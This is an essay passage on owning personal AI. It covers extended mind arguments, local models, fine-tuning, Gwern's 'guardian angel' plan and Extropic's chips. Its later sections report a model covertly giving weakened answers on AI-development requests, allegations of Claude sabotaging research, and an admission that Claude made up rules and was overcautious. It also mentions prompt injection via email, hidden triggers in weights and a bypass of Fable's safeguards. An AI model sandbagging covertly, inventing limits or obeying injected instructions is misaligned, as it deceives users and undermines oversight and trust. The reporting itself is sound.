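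Unlike a baker's skill, generative AI makes suggestions. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to clay that begins to shape itself by anticipating the potter's hands. In earlier theories, a tool only responds to its user, so the less she notices it, the more it is part of her. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo think this doesn't hold for a smart racket that adjusts a player's movements, because she may feel at one with the racket while it changes her stroke without her knowing.

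They think that working with such AI is closer to working with another person. In their example, a speaker at a conference is stuck for a word to describe Deleuze's writing, a colleague offers "abstruse", and she adopts it as her own. They use "midtention", a word from Barandiaran and Almendros's *Transforming Agency* (2024), for cases where an AI's contributions become part of something a person is intentionally making, and the person still feels to some degree like its author. This might happen if Marta and her AI wrote a recipe together, a few words at a time. If she asked for a week's menu and got a complete one back, they would call that something more like a conversation.

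Barandiaran and Almendros still don't consider the AI a person. They deny that language models are autonomous agents, by which they mean agents that sustain themselves and have goals of their own. Working without supervision, as plenty of AI systems now do, isn't enough.

In a 2024 lecture quoted in Robophilosophy's *Keynote by David Chalmers*, Chalmers said that social AI systems "will decreasingly extend the mind" as they become more like agents. A notebook does nothing until somebody opens it, but an AI that orders fish because it has noticed a discount is more like a housekeeper. Verdon conceded to Hsu that AIs with lasting memories might come to want to persist, and an AI with wants of its own would be even less a part of Marta's mind.

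An AI model might still be part of someone's mind. Clark and Chalmers thought that in an unusually close couple, one partner could store some of the other's beliefs. But it would be strange to conclude that one partner is an extension of the other, and stranger still to conclude that one should own the other.

In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) considered whether an AI model can itself have an extended memory. They connected a GPT model to a searchable store of 58 of Clark's publications. They concluded that the store was not part of the model's memory, because a separate program looked up the passages and gave them to the model, whereas Otto decides for himself to open his notebook. This is mainly the view of the lead author, Paul Smart, and the three did not all agree on how much it matters who starts the search. Newer models can choose when to look something up, which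 removes this objection.

If Smart is right, it also matters whether Marta or her AI starts a task in the kitchen. When she asks what to do with leftover rice, she is using the AI much as Otto uses his notebook, but when the AI plans and orders the week's food and asks her only to confirm, it is consulting her. *ChatGPT, extended* asks why the search program should count as part of the model and not the other way round, and someone could similarly ask why the AI should count as part of Marta's mind and not Marta as part of the AI. Clark wrote, in a passage that *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes, that the person remains the "core and currently the most active element" in extended thinking, and the word "currently" allows for that to change.

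*Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) is much more favourable to Verdon. It proposes that an AI can go from modelling someone's thinking to being part of it if the person and the AI adapt to each other, the AI does the same job as the relevant mental function, and the two are causally coupled. It challenges anyone who accepts that something is mental because of the role it plays to name what such a system still lacks. It also concedes that the theory would fail if long-term studies didn't find the convergence it predicts.

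One possible answer is that the system may serve somebody else's interests. The supermarket's AI predicts what Marta will pay for gluten-free flour and adapts to her, and she adapts to its prices. If it learned to reproduce her choices exactly, it would seem to meet all three criteria, but calling it part of her mind would be very odd.

### Theft, assault and software updates

Clark and Chalmers ended their paper by suggesting that interfering with someone's surroundings may in some cases be as serious as interfering with the person. *The ethics of extension* (Stronge, 2026) quotes an example from Chalmers's later book *Reality+*: if a smartphone is part of its owner's mind, stealing it is "more akin to assault" than to theft.

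If a model is part of someone's mind, a company that withdraws it is doing something closer to causing amnesia than to cancelling a subscription. Changing the model without telling the user would be like operating on them without consent. Surgeons need consent even for operations that help, so the company couldn't justify the change just by saying the new model was better. Accepting the terms of service would hardly count as consent. The company would presumably have to warn the user, let them refuse or delay the change, and hand over whatever it had saved about them.

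This would be difficult to apply because a company changes one model for millions of people at once, and some changes are urgent. If the assistant recommends ten times the safe amount of nitrite, the company should fix it immediately, even if some users liked it as it was. Also, a right not to lose something suddenly isn't a right to have it forever. If a neighbour has lent Otto his notebook, she shouldn't take it back without warning, but she doesn't have to keep him supplied with notebooks for life.

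A milder version of the argument doesn't require the AI to be part of someone's mind. Taking a blind man's cane does much more harm than the loss of its monetary value, whether or not the cane is part of him. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that even if an AI is only scaffolding for someone's reasoning, anyone who disrupts it owes a justification in proportion to what they cut off. Telakivi and colleagues cite a similar point by Robert Clowes, Paul Smart and Richard Heersmink, who hold that the biggest questions about responsibility, privacy and manipulation are the same whether the AI is part of the mind or only scaffolding.

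### Does it have to be hers?

None of the four conditions is about ownership. Otto's notebook would work just as well if it belonged to his care home. So an AI could be part of Marta's mind even if a company owned it. This worries Will Stronge, who runs the Autonomy Institute, a British think tank. He asks what it means to pay a monthly rent for access to part of one's own mind.

Unlike Verdon, Stronge wants the tools that people think with to become common property. He suggests a public AI agency, democratic oversight of how companies design these tools, and free or subsidised devices. He also likes the idea of AI that runs locally under its user's control, so Marta might end up with much the same machine in her kitchen under either man's plan. But Stronge would end private ownership of the infrastructure, while Verdon wants the constitution to protect that ownership. The extended mind thesis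 doesn't favour either plan, because it gives Marta a reason to want control over her AI, and private property is only one way to get it.

Owning a device doesn't always give a person control over it. The American company Second Sight sold retinal implants that gave some blind people limited sight. It stopped making them in 2019 and nearly collapsed the following year, and patients struggled to get repairs for the devices inside their eyes. Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, proposes maintainability as a further condition for extending the mind. Open weights should be fairly maintainable in the ordinary sense of the word, because anyone who has the file can work on it, though Marta may need to find somebody who knows how.

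The weights can be part of her mind even if she doesn't understand them, since hardly anyone understands their own brain. Control matters more than understanding. Telakivi and colleagues imagine a busy father, Reko, who uses an AI app to organise his work, his children's hobbies and his messages to friends. It goes well until he starts to feel that the app is making his decisions for him. If Reko had owned the weights, he could have retrained the app or deleted it, but he would still have had to notice the problem and want to fix it.

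Telakivi and colleagues contrast Reko with Riku, who can't read other people's emotions and wears a smart helmet that detects them. We readily count the helmet as part of Riku's abilities as a moral agent, but we tend to say that the app is suppressing Reko. They think this difference may be justified. If abilities such as choosing freely and acting on reasons make someone a moral agent, then whatever helps supply those abilities is part of the agent. By that standard, whether Marta's AI is part of her depends on whether it helps her make her own choices, and owning it doesn't guarantee that.

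Marta may hate to lose her own history with the AI more than the weights, which many people can share. In the abstract for a Simons Foundation seminar, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers proposes that people who use a chatbot are talking to a "quasi-agent" tied to the memory of a conversation, rather than to the model or the hardware. If he is right, a company that let Marta take her conversations and notes elsewhere would already give her much of what she wants from ownership. It would give her less if the model kept learning, because part of the history would then be in the weights.

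### What Verdon needs the thesis for

Most of Verdon's argument for personal AI requires only that people depend on it, whether or not it is part of their minds. If Marta can't manage without her assistant, the company that runs it can still steer her beliefs, raise its prices or shut down the service. The supermarket can outwit her either way. People have long defended private ownership of printing presses without claiming that a press is part of the printer's mind.

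Verdon would need the strong thesis to argue that tampering with Marta's AI injures Marta herself, so the law should protect it as it protects her body. But he might not welcome the thesis's implication that if the AI tells Marta's neighbour to use too much nitrite, Marta has in some sense told the neighbour to do so.

The strong thesis would also support his hopes for merging people and machines. If an AI is literally part of its owner, a world in which machines do most of the thinking could still be a human world, which might reassure people who don't want humans to disappear. If the AI is only a tool, its owner is doing less of the thinking. But Clark and Chalmers argued only that beliefs can extend beyond the body, and allowed that experiences might not. So their thesis gives no reason to think anyone would still be enjoying the dinners once the biological Marta was gone.

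## Can a person own, run and personalise a capable model today?

Anyone with a good laptop can now download a capable model, run it without an internet connection and keep it for as long as they like, though it is clearly weaker than the best rented assistants. They can personalise it with notes and occasional fine-tuning, but the kind of model Verdon wants, which keeps learning from its owner's daily life, is still experimental.

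### What fits on a home computer

A computer has to hold a model's weights in memory while it runs them. The memory they take up is

number of weights × bytes per weight

Developers usually publish a model's weights, or parameters, at 16 bits (two bytes) each. At that size, a model with 35 billion weights needs 70 GB of memory, more than most home computers have. Owners therefore quantise the model, which means rounding each weight to a coarser value that takes fewer bits. At 4 bits (half a byte) per weight, the same model needs 17.5 GB and fits on an expensive gaming laptop.

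The real figure is somewhat higher, because some weights can't be rounded as far without losing too much, and the computer also needs room for its record of the conversation. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka reports in *Using Local Coding Agents* that a popular 35-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.6, is about 22 GB to download and needs roughly 30 to 40 GB of memory. Rounding also makes a model slightly worse. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports that models rounded to 4 bits usually lose one to three points on a test index where the best laptop model scored 47.

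Speed depends on how fast the computer can read its memory. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a dense model uses every weight for every token. So for one user

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Apple's M4 Max laptop chip reads 546 GB a second from memory. With a dense model of 35 billion parameters at 4 bits, it has to read 17.5 GB for each token, so it can generate at most about 31 tokens a second. Real speeds are lower. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that the same chip generates 8 to 12 tokens a second with a dense model of 70 billion parameters, where reading about 40 GB per token sets a limit of just under 14.

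Many newer models raise this limit by using only some of their weights for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. The model contains many blocks of weights, the experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion per token, about 2.6 GB at 4 bits each. This raises the limit to about 210 tokens a second, though the laptop reaches only 40 to 60 because other work now takes up much of the time. The next token may need different experts, so all 117 billion parameters still have to be in fast memory.

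An owner can also get round the memory limit by accepting slower output. Willison (2026) described how the programmer Dan Woods ran a model with 397 billion parameters on a MacBook with only 48 GB of memory, by loading experts from the laptop's disk as the model needed them. The model generated about 5.5 tokens a second, so a 500-token recipe would take about a minute and a half.

That might be fine for a recipe, but current models often write out a lot of reasoning before they answer. Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B is the highest-scoring open weights model under 4B active parameters* (2026) reports that this small Chinese model writes an average of 84,000 tokens per task in the company's tests. At 31 tokens a second, that would take 45 minutes. The tasks are harder than planning dinner, but people increasingly want AI to do this sort of work.

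### Buterin's laptop

Vitalik Buterin, who proposed d/acc, has tried to live with local AI. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, Buterin (2026) wrote that he was "deeply scared" of people feeding their entire lives to AI in the cloud, and that he wanted to see how far he could get with models, files and tools on his own machine.

He mostly used the 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It generated 90 tokens a second on a laptop with an Nvidia 5090 graphics chip and 24 GB of graphics memory, 51 on a laptop with an AMD chip and 128 GB of memory, and 60 on Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop machine for AI. He found anything below 50 too annoying to be worth using. The next model up, with 122 billion parameters, didn't fit on the Nvidia laptop and ran at 18 to 22 tokens a second on the other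 two machines. One popular program couldn't fit the smaller model into 24 GB, so he switched to another program.

The model can search the web, read his email and Signal messages, and consult a folder of downloaded reference material, which he hopes will let him reveal less about himself to search engines. He gives it written instructions on where to find things. In the set-up he describes, all of the model's information about him is stored in files, and nothing it does changes its weights.

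Buterin doesn't trust the model much, so he runs it inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it can access only the files he has allowed. It can message him freely, but he must confirm messages to anyone else, in case a hostile email tricks it. He also worries that a developer might have trained a hidden trigger into the weights.

Buterin found the model excellent at familiar tasks but poor at unusual ones. It wrote a working game of Snake on the first try, but kept making mistakes on an obscure piece of cryptography. He tried writing that code by hand, then gave the problem to Anthropic's Claude, which solved it at once. The local model also gave the walking distance from Paris to Rome and back as 312.5 km, when the real distance is 2,768 km. Buterin concluded that local AI was good enough for transcription, translation and summaries, but "far from powerful enough" for many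 of the tasks he cared about most. For those, he wants a local model that sends requests to a stronger remote one while revealing as little as possible about its owner.

Buterin is rich, technically gifted and unusually determined, and he still needed to rent. Marta would have an easier time in one respect, because most of what she wants, such as dinner plans and shopping lists, is familiar and closer to Snake than to cryptography. But a small model might get a number like a nitrite dose wrong as confidently as it did the road to Rome.

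Buterin suggests that people who can't afford such a laptop should pool money with friends to buy one good machine and connect to it remotely. Few people would buy Nvidia's DGX Spark to save money. It launched at $3,999 in October 2025, enough to pay for a chatbot subscription for almost 17 years at $20 a month, a common price.

### How far behind are the models people can own?

Open-weight models have stayed a few months behind the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the scores of the leading open-weight models on 3 December and finds when a publicly available closed model first matched each one. The best, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a closed model released 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind. Kimi scored 337 and Ergo 323 on the index Raschka used, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led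 with 368. He noted that the companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a similar average lag of four months in May. The lag is longer for some skills. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, put it at four to seven months for hacking tasks, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of six to seven months. The lag was about seven months in Epoch's test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

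Hardly any owners could run these models. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up 550 GB even at 4 bits each, more than four laptops with 128 GB of memory could hold. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* reports that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, takes up about 1.56 TB and needs at least eight of Nvidia's data-centre chips. Marta may legally download it, but she would not have the hardware to run it.

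Open models fall further behind closed ones when they have to run on smaller hardware. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, campaigns for open models. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of Mozilla's September 2026 report, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the leading closed model, and the best that fits on a single GPU scored 23 points below. That GPU may not be one that people have at home, because data-centre chips can have several times the memory of a gaming card.

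| Model | Distance behind the closed frontier | When measured |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model of any size | 93 days | December 2026 |
| Best American open-weight model | 177 days | December 2026 |
| Best open model on one server | 10 index points | September 2026 |
| Best open model on one GPU | 23 index points | September 2026 |
| Best open model on one gaming card | 6 to 12 months | August 2025 |

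The last row comes from an older Epoch AI estimate for a gaming card that cost under $2,500. Epoch AI warned that the real lag might be longer, because developers often tune small models for widely used tests.

More recent scores suggest that this warning was justified. In May 2026, *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* listed a 27-billion-parameter model that scored 46 on the Artificial Analysis index, and by July the best models scored about 60. Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests in its index. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 53 on the new version. On 2 December, Artificial Analysis gave a fast 36-billion-parameter model a score of 14, and MiniCPM5, with 15 billion parameters, a score of 11. These small models are different from the one listed in May, and slower dense models may do better. But small models probably looked closer to the frontier partly because the old tests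 had become too easy to distinguish them from the best models.

Models that run at home are still improving quickly. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, the best model that fits on a 128 GB MacBook Pro went from a score of 10 to 47 between May 2024 and May 2026, while the laptop's maximum memory stayed the same. The article calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months. That is too precise, because a score of 40 doesn't mean twice the intelligence of a score of 20, and Artificial Analysis tested full-size models on servers rather than the compressed copies a laptop runs. Even so, anyone who used both models would notice the improvement.

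If Marta only wants advice that nobody can tamper with, a model a year or more behind is probably good enough. To match the supermarket's AI, she would need something close to Kimi K3.1 Pro.

A person could rent a machine to run an open-weight model, which is the cheap way to use one. Mozilla put the best open model two points behind Claude Fable 5 at 30 per cent of the price, although both prices were for models hosted on somebody else's servers.

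### Teaching a model about its owner

The simplest way to personalise a model is to save notes, such as the one about gluten. The software around the model then has to find the right notes among thousands and add them to the model's input, which engineers call retrieval. It turns each note and each new question into a long list of numbers, chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and picks the notes whose lists are closest to the question's.

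Retrieval works well when the question resembles the note. If Marta asks what to bake for the school fair, the software may fetch notes about cakes and miss the one about gluten. A sensible program would therefore include medical facts in every conversation. It can't include everything she has told it, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once.

Fine-tuning stores what the model learns in its weights. The ordinary method needs far more memory than running the model, because the computer must also store each weight's gradient, a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages that steady the training. This typically comes to about 16 bytes per weight, or 560 GB for a model with 35 billion weights.

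In 2021, Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft published a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which most hobbyists now use. Much of a language model consists of large grids of weights, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W alone and learns a correction to it, in the form of two thin matrices multiplied together:

new matrix = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has about 16.8 million entries. With a "rank" of 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they have 131,072 entries, 128 times fewer than W. The correction is limited to 16 independent directions, which is often enough to adapt a trained model. In 2023, Tim Dettmers and colleagues combined LoRA with 4-bit weights and fine-tuned a model of 65 billion parameters on a single 48 GB GPU.

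Marta could therefore train a small correction on her three hundred recipes and store it separately from the model. If she dislikes the result, she can delete the correction and keep the original model. The correction usually won't work with a different model, so she will need her recipes and notes to train a new one each time she upgrades.

Fine-tuning often personalises a model less than people expect. In 2024 Alireza Salemi and Hamed Zamani compared retrieval with a fine-tuning method called LoRA on tests that required a model to tailor its answers to individual users. Retrieving a user's past writing improved the results by about 15 per cent on average, LoRA by about 1 per cent, and the two together by about 16 per cent. LoRA did better for users who had written more. For someone who has just bought her first model, giving it notes to search is the obvious choice.

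### Learning without forgetting

Online learning is in effect continuous fine-tuning. Each new lesson is stored in the same weights as old ones, so it can overwrite them. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add one to other numbers, and then to add two. As it learned the second set of sums, it quickly lost the first. They called this catastrophic interference, though most researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting. A model that has spent a winter learning about Marta's dumplings might get worse at arithmetic or stop refusing dangerous requests.

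The usual remedy for forgetting is replay, which means mixing some older material into each round of training. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who argued early on that language models would keep improving as they grew, considers the problem largely solved. In *Guardian Angels*, Gwern argues that larger models have more spare capacity and so forget less, and that replay might add as little as 5 per cent to the cost. Other evidence is less favourable for home models. In 2023 Yun Luo and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on a series of tasks and found that the larger ones forgot more, possibly because they had more to lose. The result may not hold at the larger sizes Gwern has in mind, but it covers some models that people can easily train at home. LoRA helps somewhat. In 2024 Dan Biderman and colleagues found that models trained with it on programming and mathematics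 forgot less than fully fine-tuned ones, but also learned less.

Models also sometimes learn a fact from training in only one direction. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of a large set of celebrities, such as Tom Cruise's mother. It named the parent 79 per cent of the time, but when given the parent's name, it named the celebrity child only 33 per cent of the time. The researchers called this the reversal curse. A model rarely makes this mistake when the fact is in its input. So even if Marta had a model that learned continually, she would be wise to also keep the fact about gluten in a written note, and let the weights learn things that are harder to write down, such as how adventurous she feels on a Friday.

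### Guardian angels

The most detailed plan for a personal AI that keeps learning comes from Gwern rather than from e/acc. In *Guardian Angels* (2026), he proposes a model that imitates one person's personality, values and preferences, then does what that person would want done, but better and on a much larger scale. The person, whom he calls the principal, decides what is worth doing. The model, or guardian angel, works out how and directs other AI agents to do it. Gwern has founded a start-up to build this, so he has a financial interest in the idea.

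Gwern came to this idea partly through his great-aunt. He needed to ask to borrow her driveway, but her voicemail was always full. She had received so many scam calls that she no longer trusted herself on the telephone, and her daughter now screened everything. He wondered who would do this for him in a few years, when AI could produce scams good enough to fool anyone.

He doesn't think an ordinary assistant can, because a chatbot is supposed to help whoever gives it instructions and can't reliably tell its owner's words from a stranger's. If an email says to forward all passwords to an address in Russia, the chatbot may treat that as one more instruction. A model that has learned to be Marta would treat the email as she does, as a strange message from somebody she doesn't know.

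Gwern also complains that developers train assistants to please the average user, although users want different things, and he thinks this makes the assistants' writing bland. He says assistants do the minimum on any task that nobody can easily check, and that they forget corrections, so the time he spends explaining a mistake is wasted. He believes the companies would rather replace their users than make them more capable, because an AI that has to wait for a human can never work much faster than the human does.

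The training would go roughly like this:

1. Start with a large model whose training has left it able to write in many voices, and not only as a polite assistant.
2. Train it on everything the principal has written, together with the model's own commentary on what each text reveals.
3. Keep adjusting the weights as the principal works, with some replay of older material.
4. Run several differently trained copies, and when they disagree about what the principal would want, ask.
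5. Train on the answer, so that the same question never comes up again.

The fourth and fifth steps matter most. Suppose three copies of Marta's angel all predict that she would refuse to pay £200 for a knife, but disagree about whether she would invite the neighbour to dinner. The angel can skip the question about the knife and ask her about the neighbour. Gwern hopes that over time it will need to ask only a few hard questions a day. He connects this to DAgger, a method from robotics. A robot that learns only by watching a good driver never sees what to do once the car has drifted off course. In DAgger, the robot drives and the expert says what it should have done in the situations it got into. DAgger comes with mathematical limits on how many mistakes the learner will make, but these assume that the expert gives consistent answers, and people often change their minds.

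Continual learning would be expensive. Gwern estimates that each learning step takes about twice as much computing as running the model once, so an angel costs more than three times as much as a model with fixed weights. At that rate, three copies would cost about nine times as much, although he says only that they would cost more than six times as much. He advises designers to aim for a system that costs over $1,000 a month and to start with chief executives and researchers, for whom that is little money.

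Gwern also argues against running the angel at home. Most people don't want to look after a server, and home servers have limited electricity, unreliable connections and a risk of theft. He would put each angel on a tamper-resistant machine in a data centre. Its user would connect over an encrypted link and could check the machine for interference. Like Verdon, he wants an AI that answers only to its user, but he would have users give up owning the computer to get it.

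He doesn't have a working angel yet. In summer 2026 he was exploring the simplest prototype, a model with under 100 billion parameters that he would train on about a gigabyte of his own text, including more than a million chat messages. He wants to be able to give it one sentence describing an essay and get back something he could publish without embarrassment. He hopes eventually to become 100 times more productive. He chose himself because hardly anyone else has so much writing to train on, so success would be weak evidence that it would work for people who write little. He expects careful questions to make up for the missing text, because he thinks people's personalities and values vary in relatively few ways.

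The claim about security is also untested, and Gwern labels it as speculation. He writes that an angel is "by definition" allied with its principal, but the definition can't guarantee that training produces such a model. A model that predicts what Marta would say won't necessarily pursue her goals. A faithful imitation would presumably copy her weaknesses too, so if she falls for a sob story about a stranded cousin, her angel might as well. On the telephone, Gwern's great-aunt needed her daughter, who cared about her and was harder to fool, rather than a copy of herself.

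### How well do models imitate particular people?

Style is the easiest part to copy. In 2023 Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, already an old model, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, then had experts on his work try to pick his answer to each from a set of five, where the other four were the model's. The experts were right 51 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. People without a background in philosophy did little better than guessing.

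As Gwern says, training a model on an author also seems to work much better than asking it for an imitation. In 2025 Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues had professionally trained writers and AI models imitate well-known authors in short passages. When the models had only instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the humans' versions. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on each author's books, expert readers preferred the AI's versions for both quality and closeness to the author's style. Fine-tuning cost a median of $81 per author.

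Predicting what a person thinks is harder. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, put each transcript in a model's prompt, and had the model answer a long social survey as that person. It matched about 69 per cent of the person's answers. When the people took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated only about 81 per cent of their own answers, so the researchers rated the model 85 per cent as accurate as the person. A model given only basic facts such as age, sex and race scored 71 per cent on the same scale.

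That result is less impressive than it sounds, because if four in five people give the same answer to a question, a model can be right 80 per cent of the time without any information about the person it is imitating. A tougher test is whether it can predict how people differ. In 2025 Tianyi Peng and colleagues built "digital twins" from people's answers to hundreds of questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. The average correlation between a person's responses and their twin's was about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The twins' responses also varied less than the people's.

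Both projects kept the weights fixed and gave the model a description of the person, a method Gwern expects to fail. Neither tested an angel that learns for years and can ask questions, so his plan might work much better. But this evidence suggests that Marta's AI would be better at writing a convincing email in her name than at predicting whether she would have sent it.

### Chips that use noise

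If computing became thousands of times cheaper, an angel's running costs would hardly matter. Verdon's company, Extropic, is trying to achieve this with thermodynamic computing. Ordinary chips use enough energy to keep the random motion of electrons from turning a 1 into a 0. When a program needs randomness, the chip has to do extra calculation to imitate it. Extropic's circuits get randomness directly from the electrons' motion.

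The basic part is a circuit that flips randomly between 0 and 1. Engineers call it a p-bit, short for probabilistic bit. A control voltage sets how often it is 1:

probability of a 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

When the control signal x is 0, the p-bit is equally likely to come up 0 or 1. When x is 2, it comes up 1 about 88 per cent of the time. A chip has a grid of p-bits, and each one's signal depends on the current values of its neighbours. If the connection between two p-bits is positive, they tend to agree. After many rounds of flipping, the grid produces some patterns often and others almost never. Training adjusts the connections until the common patterns look like the training data, such as pictures of shirts.

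Connections strong enough to describe a complicated picture also tend to trap the grid in one pattern, so getting a fresh sample takes a very long time. In October 2025, Andraž Jelinčič and colleagues at Extropic, including Verdon, published a design that works around this with a chain of simpler steps. The first step starts from pure noise, and each step removes a little of it, as many image generators do.

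They estimated that a chip with this design would use about 10,000 times less energy per picture than a GPU producing pictures of similar quality. The comparison used Fashion-MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel pictures of clothes, which they reduced to black and white. They had made and measured the random-bit circuit, but they simulated the full machine and calculated its energy use from a physical model. Extropic also announced a development kit with small prototype chips that month, and a larger chip with hundreds of thousands of p-bits for 2026. Its first prototypes, described in 2024, were superconducting circuits that work only at extremely low temperatures, so a design made from ordinary transistors was progress towards a machine that people could keep at home.

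Verdon hopes for 10,000 times more intelligence per watt. The 2025 estimate is also 10,000-fold, but it concerns the energy needed to generate a blurry image of a shirt. The paper includes no tests of language, reasoning or planning.

Size is only part of the gap. The program running a language model usually picks each token at random, using the probabilities the model gives, but this sampling is a tiny share of the work. Nearly all the energy goes into reading weights and multiplying by them, and Marta's laptop would do this just as slowly with a perfect source of random numbers attached. Even if sampling took up half of a system's energy, cutting its energy use by a factor of 10,000 would only cut the total roughly in half. To get anything like the full saving, Extropic or somebody else would have to invent a new kind of language model that does most of its work by sampling, and train it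 to match models on which other companies have spent many billions of dollars.

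## Would personal AI spread power or concentrate it?

Suppose Extropic, or somebody else, makes computing cheap enough for every household to run a good model. Verdon thinks no company or government could then dominate everyone else, because it would face millions of people whose own AIs work for them. Owning a model would protect Marta quite well from the company that now rents her an assistant, but much less from an organisation running a million copies of the same model. It also wouldn't make an employer or a government need her.

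### When Fable held back

Verdon cites Fable 5 as an example of what a provider can do to its customers. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026 alongside Mythos 5, which has the same weights. Fable was for the public and had extra safeguards around hacking and biology, while only a small number of vetted organisations could use Mythos.

Anthropic published a 319-page document with the models, and one paragraph of it concerned people who use Fable to build other advanced AI. Willison (2026) quotes the original wording in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. If someone asked for help with, say, the infrastructure for training a large language model, Fable would give a worse answer without telling the user. Anthropic could do this by altering the request, steering the model's internal calculations away from certain behaviour, or applying a small fine-tuned correction. It expected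 this to affect about 3 in every 10,000 requests.

According to the revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company set the limits because it feared speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, so the limits also protected its business.

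Anthropic backed down within about a day. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). When Fable's apps detect such a request, they now pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8, and tell the user.

Verdon was referring to these limits when he accused Fable of "sabotaging" knowledge of machine learning. Other critics also used the word that week, and it fairly describes deliberately giving a paying customer a weakened answer without saying so. He also told Hsu that Anthropic was quietly poisoning people's source of truth. That goes further than the evidence, because Anthropic described giving less help and didn't mention feeding people falsehoods. He can only guess that Anthropic's motive was self-preservation. The public learned about the limits from Anthropic's own document, so the case is weak evidence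 of what a company could do if it disclosed nothing.

A provider's chatbot can also steer users without the company having decided that it should. In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball and other unrelated subjects. The company said that someone had changed Grok's standing instructions without permission, and it started to publish those instructions. Verdon thought Musk had founded xAI partly to prevent such steering.

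Suspicion of Anthropic returned in November. Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude*, a Vietnamese news report, says that Pietro Schirano, a start-up founder, alleged that Claude sabotages AI research at every stage. Edwin Arbus, a spokesman for Anthropic, denied this, saying that Claude was sometimes overcautious and clung to rules it had made up during long tasks. MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026) reports the same denial, and the admission that the company had once hidden limits. Arbus also told users that Anthropic had reduced the AI-research ability of its newer model, Fable 5.2, but he distinguished this from secretly sabotaging anyone's work.

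Some of the accusers had questioned Claude and taken its apologies as confessions. Drew Breunig, another founder whom Soha quotes, pointed out that chatbots nearly always apologise, even when they are right. But he thought Anthropic had lost the trust of people working at the frontier of AI. Customers now have to wonder whether each bad answer is an ordinary mistake or a deliberate one, which is very hard to tell from the chat alone.

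Owning the weights doesn't rule out hidden weaknesses. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, by asking it to write software. About 19 per cent of its programs had serious security flaws. When the request mentioned that the customer was an industrial site in Tibet, the figure rose to about 27 per cent. CrowdStrike suspected this was an accidental side effect of training the model to respect Chinese political rules. Marta wouldn't have noticed the problem, whether she ran the model at home or used it through an app. But researchers could ask the same file thousands of questions and publish what they found, knowing that nobody would change it in the meantime. A household that owns the model benefits from that work even if its members couldn't do it themselves.

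### Eighteen days in June

On Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic switched off Fable and Mythos for everyone. This was a separate dispute, in which the US government was the one that wanted to restrict access.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Kahn (2026) reported that the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules that normally stop companies from selling sensitive technology abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality on the spot, so it cut off Americans too. Customers could still use its older models, which were good but not its best.

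Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said every model it tested could write the same code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7. If so, the government shut down a rented model over something people could do with a model they had already downloaded. Most of these details come from Anthropic, though, which had good reason to make the order look excessive.

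On 26 June, the Commerce Department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos again but left the restrictions on Fable in place, according to Fortune (2026). Four days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model. His letter came 18 days after the order, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick said publicly that the government had been working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

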